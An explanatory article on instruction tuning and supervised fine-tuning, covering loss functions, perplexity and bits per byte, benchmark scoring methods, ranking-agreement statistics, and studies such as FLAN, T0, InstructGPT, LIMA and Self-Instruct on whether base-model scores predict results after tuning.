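# Instruction tuning and specialised fine-tuning: how general model ability reaches downstream tasks, and whether benchmark scores predict the result

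## What a base model can do and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for every fragment that could come next. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick a fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of general text to produce a base model. They then train it further, on far less data, to answer questions, follow instructions or do the work of one field. Few organisations can pay for the first stage, so most people who want a model for a particular job tune somebody else's base model. They often choose among the many available by comparing test scores. Whether scores from before the tuning predict results after it depends a good deal on which models one compares.

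### From predicting text to answering a request

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pre-training, the model reads real text and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) to lower the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. It is hard to predict the next line of a proof or a chemistry lesson without some grasp of the subject, so a model that gets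 good at prediction acquires a lot of facts and skills.

A base model learns to predict text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, because such questions often appear in lists. The fact may well be in the weights, and a prompt such as "The capital of France is" could bring it out. Lambert also compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly begins with George W. Bush, but continues with state governors, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A poor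 answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability, which makes base models awkward to test.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the order of the later stages, because it gives the full recipe, including the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code, then trained on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage they call midtraining, and then on 50 or 100 billion more in a mix that featured long documents. These stages produced the base model and used more than 90% of the computing. For the version that reasons at length before it answers, post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and answers. The second stage was preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is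 better than the other. The last was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward whenever an automatic check finds the answer right.

The two halves are less distinct than their names suggest. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so the "base" model had been trained on both before post-training began. Recipes have also become more varied. Lambert describes newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, whose developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then combine their skills by distillation, training a single student model to match the specialists.

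Supervised fine-tuning, the stage that matters most in what follows, keeps the loss from pre-training and changes what counts towards it. Each training example has a prompt $P_i$ and an answer $R_i$ made of tokens $r_{i,1}, r_{i,2}$ and so on. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1})}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

where $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The prompt appears only behind the bar, as context. The model pays for a badly predicted answer token and pays nothing for a badly predicted question, so it learns to produce answers and gets no practice at producing questions. When the prompts are requests for many different tasks, the procedure is instruction tuning.

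Counting only answer tokens in the loss is a convention, and it may not be the best one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tuned 525 models with various weights on prompt and answer tokens. The conventional setting did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of base model and training data. The best weighting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. This figure somewhat overstates the gain, because they chose the best of 35 weightings for each combination using the same benchmarks that measured the gain.

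### Perplexity and bits per byte

The most direct test of a base model is the task it trained on. The tester takes held-out text, meaning text kept out of the training data, and computes the model's perplexity on it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average pre-training penalty, which makes the penalty easier to interpret. Lower values are better, and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

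Perplexity has a drawback when two models cut text into tokens differently. A tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) with a large vocabulary produces fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an average per token means different things for the two models. The common remedy is to spread the total penalty over bytes, the units in which computers store text. With $B$ bytes of text,

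$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B} \log_2 \text{PPL}$$

A perplexity of 8 equals 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte to compare models across tokenizations on 18,523 held-out documents from sources such as books, Reddit and Wikipedia.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, using untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should give them all the same score. But as the vocabulary grows, the number of tokens per byte falls and the bits per token rise, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Sharing a tokenizer removes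 this distortion from comparisons between models, and perplexity and bits per byte then rank them in the same order on any given text.

### Scoring a benchmark by likelihood or by generated text

Most claims about what a model can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In many of them the model never writes anything. The test program takes a question $x$ and a few candidate answers, computes how probable each candidate is as a continuation, and marks the model right if the correct one comes out highest. For a candidate $a$ of $m$ tokens the quantity is

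$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

There is more than one way to score a multiple-choice question from the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate this with a question from ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, about which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. The prompt can list safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron under the letters A to D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters. Or the prompt can show only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the four phrases. Comparing phrases favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one, so testers often divide by the length of the answer to offset that. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) adds a version with no wrong options, which records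 how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar method with their small experimental models, measuring bits per byte on the correct answers, because models that small often score no better than chance on the ordinary tests.

Other benchmarks have the model write its answer. A program then extracts the final answer, usually by matching a pattern, and compares it with the answer key. For programming tasks, it runs the code. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that generated answers are closer to how people use models, but likelihood scoring can rank base models that cannot yet write a decent answer. Pattern matching may also mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form, so scores depend on format as well as knowledge.

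The effect can be large. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, using both multiple-choice and written answers. Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8 on multiple choice but 12.4 on written answers, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.1 and 73.9. Gemma's written answers probably scored low because they ran on too long or took a form that the scorer did not accept, rather than because the model read the passage poorly, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

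Solved examples in the prompt help by showing a base model what an answer should look like. A zero-shot prompt contains only the problem to be solved. A few-shot prompt puts several solved problems first, and the model, which is good at continuing patterns, tends to answer in the same form. Few-shot prompting thus does a small part of the job of tuning without changing the weights. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, uses eight examples for the maths word problems of GSM8K, three for the short programming tasks of MBPP, and none for HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

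### The transfer assumption

Anyone who picks a base model by its scores assumes that the model that scores better before tuning will do better after it. There are decent reasons to think so. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but with much less data and smaller steps, which Lambert says are typically a tenth to a hundredth of the size. This suggests that most of what the tuned model can do comes from the base. Lambert calls this the elicitation view of post-training, in which the later stages draw out ability that is already there. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and kept most of the pre-training unchanged.

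The OLMoE result also suggests that a lead of two or three points between base models may not survive tuning, since a better tuning recipe can add 13 points. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek used roughly 5% as much computing on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pre-training the base model. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal, which leaves more room for abilities that the base model lacked.

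The assumption bundles together three claims that can come apart, and it helps to put them as separate questions:

- Across models of different sizes, do higher scores before tuning go with higher scores after it?
- Given two models of the same size, built from different data or with different training settings, do the scores pick the one that will be better after tuning?
- Do scores after tuning predict how well the model performs in use, on real requests with no answer key?

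Scores taken before tuning predict results after tuning fairly easily when models differ in size, because larger models with more training tend to be better at most things at both stages. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) notes that perplexity tracks performance well in studies that vary scale, but that its value for choosing among models of the same size was unclear. Developers face this choice when memory or cost has already fixed the size. Scores taken before tuning may also reflect how familiar a model is with a type of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two maths benchmarks ranked models differently until every model had the same preparation, an approach called train-before-test.

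### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Suppose a developer tests four base models, two large and two small, before and after the same tuning. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Size | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | 70 | 78 |
| B | large | 68 | 80 |
| C | small | 42 | 50 |
| D | small | 40 | 52 |

Four models rank A, B, C, D before tuning and B, A, D, C after it. They form six pairs. Four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) keep their order, and two (A and B, C and D) flip. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that keep their order, here 4/6 or 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

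Kendall's tau starts from the same count. It takes the number of agreeing pairs $C$, subtracts the number of disagreeing pairs $D$, and divides by the total number of pairs $T$. In the example that is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If there are no ties, every pair either agrees or disagrees, so $D = T - C$ and

$$\tau = \frac{C - (T - C)}{T} = \frac{2C}{T} - 1, \qquad \text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{T} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

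*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation for the related problem of whether small models rank training data sets in the same order as large ones. The conversion puts results from studies that report different measures on one scale. A tau of 0.6 is a pairwise accuracy of 80%, and a tau of zero is a pairwise accuracy of 50%, which is chance level.

The conversion from tau to accuracy is no longer exact when there are ties. If C and D had tied after tuning, four pairs would agree, one would disagree and one would be tied. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes the two usual treatments. Tau-a still divides by all six pairs and gives 0.50, while tau-b uses a smaller divisor to allow for the tie and gives 0.55. The conversion would turn 0.50 into an accuracy of 75%, although only 67% of the pairs agree.

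A third common measure, the Pearson correlation, uses the scores themselves rather than their order. For scores $x_i$ before tuning and $y_i$ after it, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, where the extremes mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. For the four models it is 0.99, even though the scores before tuning picked the wrong model in both choices between models of equal size. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the wide gap between the large and small models. A high Pearson correlation across models of very different sizes is therefore relevant to the question about sizes, but may be worth nothing to someone choosing between A and B.

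The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores can be much weaker among models of roughly similar size. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte on a benchmark's text with the score on that benchmark for 85 such models, which had the same number of layers and the same training documents but different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte is better, so a good predictor would have a correlation near −1. The study found −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval, −0.22 on MBPP and +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for, which is only 9% even for GSM8K.

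Small gaps are also unreliable because scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. When Heineman and colleagues tested the last 30 checkpoints of training for models with one billion parameters, scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A led B by two points before tuning. If both scores varied that much, B might have scored higher than A a few checkpoints earlier.

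## Instruction tuning: teaching a base model to follow requests

All four models in that example went through the same tuning, but real recipes vary widely. The usual first step is instruction tuning, which should enable a model to carry out kinds of request it was not trained on. One of the earliest large examples is FLAN, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues describe in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters (weights). When they asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

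### From a raw dataset to a training pair

Wei and colleagues built their training data from 62 existing datasets, which they grouped into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and judging whether a review is positive. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are requests with gaps that a program fills from one record of the dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.

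COPA, a small dataset about everyday causes and effects, shows how the conversion works. One of its records looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence | I packed up my belongings. |
| Question type | cause |
| Candidate 0 | I was hunting for a new apartment. |
| Candidate 1 | I was moving out of my apartment. |
| Label | 1 |

The template copies the sentence into the prompt, adds the question "What is the cause?" and lists both candidates under the word OPTIONS. The program then replaces the label with the text of candidate 1. This gives a training pair, with prompt $P_i$ and answer $R_i$ in the notation of the loss above. That loss is usually computed only on the tokens of the answer, which here is the sentence about moving out.

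The prompt lists the options because likelihood scoring has a weakness. A base model may spread its probability for "yes" over many ways of agreeing, so that the word "yes" scores lower than "no" even when agreement is more probable overall. Listing the options shows the model which wordings count.

The program mixes all the datasets, picks a random template for each example and uses at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset, so that the largest do not dominate. Tuning FLAN took 30,000 steps, less than 2% as many as pre-training.

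Wei and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to follow requests in general by giving it kinds of task it had not been tuned on. They held back whole clusters of similar tasks and tuned a separate model for each test. For example, COPA belongs to the commonsense cluster, so the model they tested on translation was tuned on COPA, while the model they tested on COPA was tuned on no commonsense datasets.

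### The first large recipes

FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. FLAN's results used the best prompt template for each dataset, chosen on separate data. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative, because both had the same pre-training.

| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, a few examples | FLAN, no examples |
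|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI R1 (does a statement follow from a passage?) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| E2E (describing a restaurant from a data record) | 6.2 | 56.7 | 44.8 |

The translation and restaurant scores measure overlap with reference texts, and the others are percentages of correct answers. In the first three rows, FLAN without examples scored almost exactly the same as the base model with a few examples. It looks as if the base model already had the ability and tuning removed the need for examples. On ANLI, however, examples did not help the base model, while tuning added eight points. On restaurant descriptions, tuning produced most of the improvement that examples did.

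The scores in the first column would have been a very poor guide to the tuned results. A score of 51 on SST-2 is about what guessing would give, yet the same weights could reach 92. Few-shot scores look like a much better guide, at least on these tasks.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amount to continuing a text. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, the base model scored 57.0 and FLAN scored 56.4. FLAN outperformed the base model on only three of seven such tasks.

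Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered. Tuning on only inputs and outputs cut the average score over four held-out clusters from 55.2 to 37.3. Labelling each input with the name of its task and dataset gave about 47. However, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. They guessed that learning the forty or so tuning tasks filled the small models' capacity.

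That can't be a general rule, because Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found gains at 3 and 11 billion parameters. Their model, T0, started from T5, a Google model with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts and were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to merge two posts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size.

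Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different pre-training or their own more varied prompts could explain the disagreement about small models. In their tests, increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, whereas Wei and colleagues found that extra templates made almost no difference. Neither team ran the experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

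Google then scaled the method up with Flan-PaLM (2022). The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it was tuned on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets, and that its largest version beat the untuned PaLM by 9.4% on average. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tasks by tuning five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the same data, from 8 tasks up to all of them. Scores on MMLU, a held-out multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 100 to 200 tasks helped about as much as going from 200 to 400. Only the smallest T5 peaked before the full set. On tasks included in the tuning, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, though less in the larger models.

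For someone choosing a base model, their most useful experiment is one in which the base model stays the same. They tuned a T5 with 3 billion parameters on four different public collections and tested each result on MMLU without examples:

| Tuning data | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 |
| Flan 2021 | 41.4 |
| P3++ (an extended version of T0's prompts) | 46.1 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 |

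Scores differ by almost 15 points among models tuned from the same starting weights. Removing only the inverted tasks from Flan 2022 lowered its score to 41.7. As with OLMoE, changing the tuning can outweigh a base model's lead of several points.

Instruction tuning can also make a model easier to tune again. Wei and colleagues tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains ten artificial tokens placed before every input. With 32 training examples from RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, FLAN scored 83.0 and its base model scored 52.4, barely above chance. With the full training set, the scores were 91.7 and 82.0. FLAN's instruction tuning had included no tasks of this type, so its advantage was general, and it was larger when training data was scarce.

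*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) aimed instead to make GPT-3 give answers that people like, and tested the resulting model, InstructGPT, on the kinds of prompt that OpenAI's customers send. Annotators wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations for the supervised stage, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. People then ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to produce answers that this second model rated highly.

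Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Only the smaller model was tuned, so this doesn't show that size stops mattering when both models have had the same tuning. Human preferences can also differ greatly from benchmark results. Longpre and colleagues point out that this kind of tuning improved open-ended answers but made models worse at many traditional language tasks.

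### What has changed since 2022

Supervised tuning now often uses millions of examples, both human-written and synthetic, according to *From Tokens To Agents*. InstructGPT used only 13,000, but other early datasets were already this large. Longpre and colleagues counted 4.4 million examples in FLAN's collection and 15 million in Flan 2022, though these were generated from old academic datasets using templates. The source of the examples has changed more than their number, since models now write many of the tasks and answers, an approach that Self-Instruct helped to start in late 2022.

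Current recipes also have more stages. FLAN had one, with mostly short answers, whereas supervised tuning is only the first of three post-training stages for Olmo 3's reasoning version. In 2021, comparing a base model with its tuned version isolated the effect of instruction tuning fairly well, although web text already contained many questions and answers, as Sanh and colleagues observe. Olmo 3's base model was also trained on instructions during midtraining, so the gap between it and its tuned version should be smaller.

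### Whether tuning adds abilities or brings them out

The first three rows of the FLAN table fit the elicitation view of post-training. *LIMA* (2023) proposed a strong form of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough. *LIMA* tuned the base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent, helpful style. Human judges rated the tuned model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on a system for summarising scientific literature.

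This result is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it only weakly supports the strong form of the claim. GPT-4 won the other 57%, and since it started from a different base model, the comparison can't show how much of LIMA's shortfall came from tuning and how much from pre-training. People comparing open-ended answers are also likely to reward style, which tuning can supply under the hypothesis. A fairer test would use problems with right and wrong answers.

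In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran tests of that kind on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts at once. Performance followed a power law in the number of tuning examples, so each doubling of the examples changed it by a similar proportion. They found no sign that a small set had taught the model everything it could use, and they conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

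The power law alone doesn't settle the matter, because mathematical ability may simply be harder to bring out than a polite tone, and so take more examples. Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. After suitable post-training, models got much better at taking in new knowledge and using it to answer questions that combine several facts. Under the strict version of the hypothesis, post-training should give models almost no new knowledge to use.

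*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of the change from tuning is superficial. The method isolates the superficial part, adds only that part to the base model, and compares the result with the fully tuned model. The superficial part accounted for much of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but a clear gap remained between the two models in mathematics.

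How much tuning adds beyond style seems to depend on the task, and this affects whether base scores predict scores after tuning. If tuning only changed style, the better base model would nearly always become the better tuned model, as long as the test before tuning had accurately measured what each model knew. In mathematics the tuning data contributes more, which leaves more room for the models' ranking to change.

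### When the base model scores higher

Sometimes the tuned model does worse than the base model it came from. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight pairs of base and tuned models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They scored them by pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 sampled answers is right. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the base model won seven of the eight pairs when the prompt held no solved examples, often by about 30 points. With eight examples, each side won four pairs and no gap was larger than 7.4 points. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

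| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns. That may be partly true, but the study tested base and tuned models differently. For a base model, the program started each of the 20 answers with a different first token, a method called CoT decoding, and a small separate model picked out the final answer. A tuned model had to put its reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and the program sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.05.

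Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$. If a model is split 60 to 40 between two tokens, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at the normal temperature of 1. At 0.05 they become $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, so the 20 samples from a tuned model must often have been near copies.

This matters a lot for pass@20. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

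$$\text{pass@}20 = 1 - (1-p)^{20}$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 99%. If all 20 attempts are the same, it stays at 20%. The base models had close to 20 independent attempts, and the tuned models may have had little more than one. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left testing both with identical sampling to future work.

Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned models did well with eight examples in the prompt. Without examples, the best tuned model was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of all, which beat the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 by 17 points. Kimi-K2 seems far more likely to have had trouble with the prompt or the answer format than to be worse at school arithmetic, and the examples presumably cleared up that trouble.

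The same scores can also be used to compare the ranking of the eight base models with their ranking after tuning. With eight examples in the prompt, 21 of the 28 pairs of models keep their order after tuning, a Kendall's tau of about 0.54. Without examples, only 11 pairs do, and tau is −0.18, so the base ranking did worse than guessing. The models are the same in both cases, so whether the transfer assumption looks fairly sound or useless depends only on the prompt.

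Grading causes similar trouble on Math-500, a set of harder problems. One grading program gave the base version of Qwen3-14B a lead of 10.8 points over the tuned version, while another gave it a lead of 0.8. For Kimi-K2, the base version scored higher with one program and the tuned version scored higher with the other. One of the programs treated two ways of typesetting a quarter as different numbers. Some results held with both programs, such as the tuned Llama3-3B's lead of more than 30 points over its base version.

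Munjal and colleagues also tested the models on Math-Perturb Hard, which changes Math-500 problems so that a memorised method no longer works. The tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2 to 76.3 and the tuned Llama3-70B from 59.8 to 22.2. The paper gives these scores only for tuned models, so we can't tell from them whether base models would have fallen less.

MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, has scores for both base and instruction-tuned models. Without solved examples, the base model won six of the eight pairs overall, and all eight in the risk and diagnosis categories. Clinical formulas in those categories often produce a small whole number or a yes or no. Twenty varied guesses have a good chance of including the right answer, so the sampling may again have helped the base models. The data also probably contain copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which are unrelated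 models, have identical scores in six of the seven categories, and one full row of scores for the base Qwen3-0.6B reappears under Qwen3-8B. The MedCalc tests need to be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

### Knowledge of real populations

Tuning might also damage what a model knows about how common things are, since it rewards one good answer over a spread of plausible ones. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge against large American surveys. A typical question asks whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with A for "yes" and B for "no". If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, its estimate for "yes" is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The test averages the estimates over both orders of the options and compares the result with the survey. A score of 100 means that the model's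 estimates are statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and 0 means that they are no better than a simple baseline, such as giving every answer the same probability.

One study compared base and tuned versions of models on 94 tasks that combine two to five personal characteristics, such as age, sex and income. On average, the tuned versions matched or beat the base versions in every model family. On some tasks, the base version scored zero and the tuned version scored above zero. The tuned versions did worse on others, mostly in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

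All the scores were low. The best tuned model averaged 17 out of 100 on these tasks, or 33 when asked for the probability directly. On a subset of the tasks, predicting the national average for everyone would have scored 46. The scoring also slightly favours tuning because scores cannot go below zero. If a base model starts at zero, tuning can raise its score but cannot lower it, even if its estimates move further from the survey.

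## Instruction data that models write themselves

People wrote the templates for FLAN and T0 and the answers for InstructGPT. This is expensive, and researchers tend to write the kinds of tasks that their field already studies. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write nearly all of the instruction data, then tuned GPT-3 on it. Training a model on its own output can hardly add facts that it doesn't have, so any gain must come mostly from something other than new knowledge.

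### The Self-Instruct procedure

The procedure starts from a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each task has an instruction and one instance, which is an input (sometimes empty) together with the output that the model should give. A program then repeats four steps:

1. It draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 and ends the prompt with "Task 9:", so GPT-3 continues the list with new tasks.
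2. A prompt with 31 solved examples asks GPT-3 whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes instances for the task. It normally writes an input and then the output. For a classification task, it writes the possible answers first and then an input to fit each one.
4. A filter removes instructions that are too similar to one already in the pool. It also removes tasks that mention images or graphs, duplicate instances, and outputs that only repeat the input. The rest join the pool.

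For classification tasks, the answer must be generated before the input, because GPT-3 otherwise favours one answer. When it wrote the input first for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote sentences that had none.

The filter measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which also serves as the test score later on. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

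$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

If the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea", the new instruction "Write a short story about the sea" matches it in six of seven words. That makes 12 of the pair's 14 words shared, a score of 0.86, and the filter rejects anything at 0.7 or above. "List three facts about the sea" shares only "about the sea" with the original, which is 6 of 13 words, so it scores 0.46 and is kept.

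The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances and cost about $600. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 with two passes through the data, which cost another $338. They varied the prompt layout so that the model would not depend on one layout.

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited it in 79%. The output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and all three parts were sound in 54%. One flawed item is the question "What is your salary?", which GPT-3 answered with a few lines of Python. The checking seems lenient in places. The researcher rated an explanation of how to tie shoelaces as fully valid, although its method is to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end.

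### How much of the gain was format

The main test used *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,616 tasks with written definitions. It sets aside 119 English tasks for testing, with up to 100 instances each, and scores answers by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100. When the prompt contained only the task definition, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

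Nearly matching InstructGPT with 175 human-written tasks is impressive, but GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 is suspiciously low, since a program that just copies the input scores 14.2 on this test. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. They set no stop sequence (a string that ends the answer when the model produces it), so its answers could run on. ROUGE-L scores fall sharply when an answer contains extra text. If the right answer has five words, and a model gives exactly those words followed by 200 others, it scores 2 × 5/(5 + 205), which is 4.8 out of 100.

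Solved examples in the prompt greatly improved the untuned GPT-3's score. With the task definition and two examples, it scored 45.0, according to Wang, Mishra and colleagues, which is higher than the self-tuned GPT-3 scored without examples. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have cut off long answers differently. Even so, most of the 33-point gain from self-tuning seems to come from answering in the expected form and then stopping. The gain on this benchmark also took very little data, levelling off after a few hundred instructions.

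Format does not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also wrote 252 practical requests, such as drafting emails and planning trips, and two of them rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On these requests, quality rose until the tuning data reached about 16,000 instructions. The self-tuned GPT-3 scored within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001 and well above versions of GPT-3 tuned on human-written academic tasks. Having a later InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs in the training data improved the result by another 10%, so the wrong answers had done some harm.

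The errors may have done limited harm because, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues note, most flawed items were still in the correct format or partly right. A false one-sentence answer can teach a model to reply in one sentence as well as a true one can. The errors also came from GPT-3 itself. Training a model on mistakes it was already likely to make should change it less than training it on mistakes from another source, although the study did not test this.

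### A ranking that tuning reversed

The same test includes a small case where the transfer assumption failed. Before tuning, T5 beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on prompts that contained only the task definition, but GPT-3 was ahead after both had trained on data from the same collections.

| Preparation | Prompt | T5 (11 billion parameters) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | definition only | 25.7 | 6.8 |
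| None | definition and two examples | 30.2 | 45.0 |
| Tuned on T0's data | definition only | 33.1 | 37.9 |
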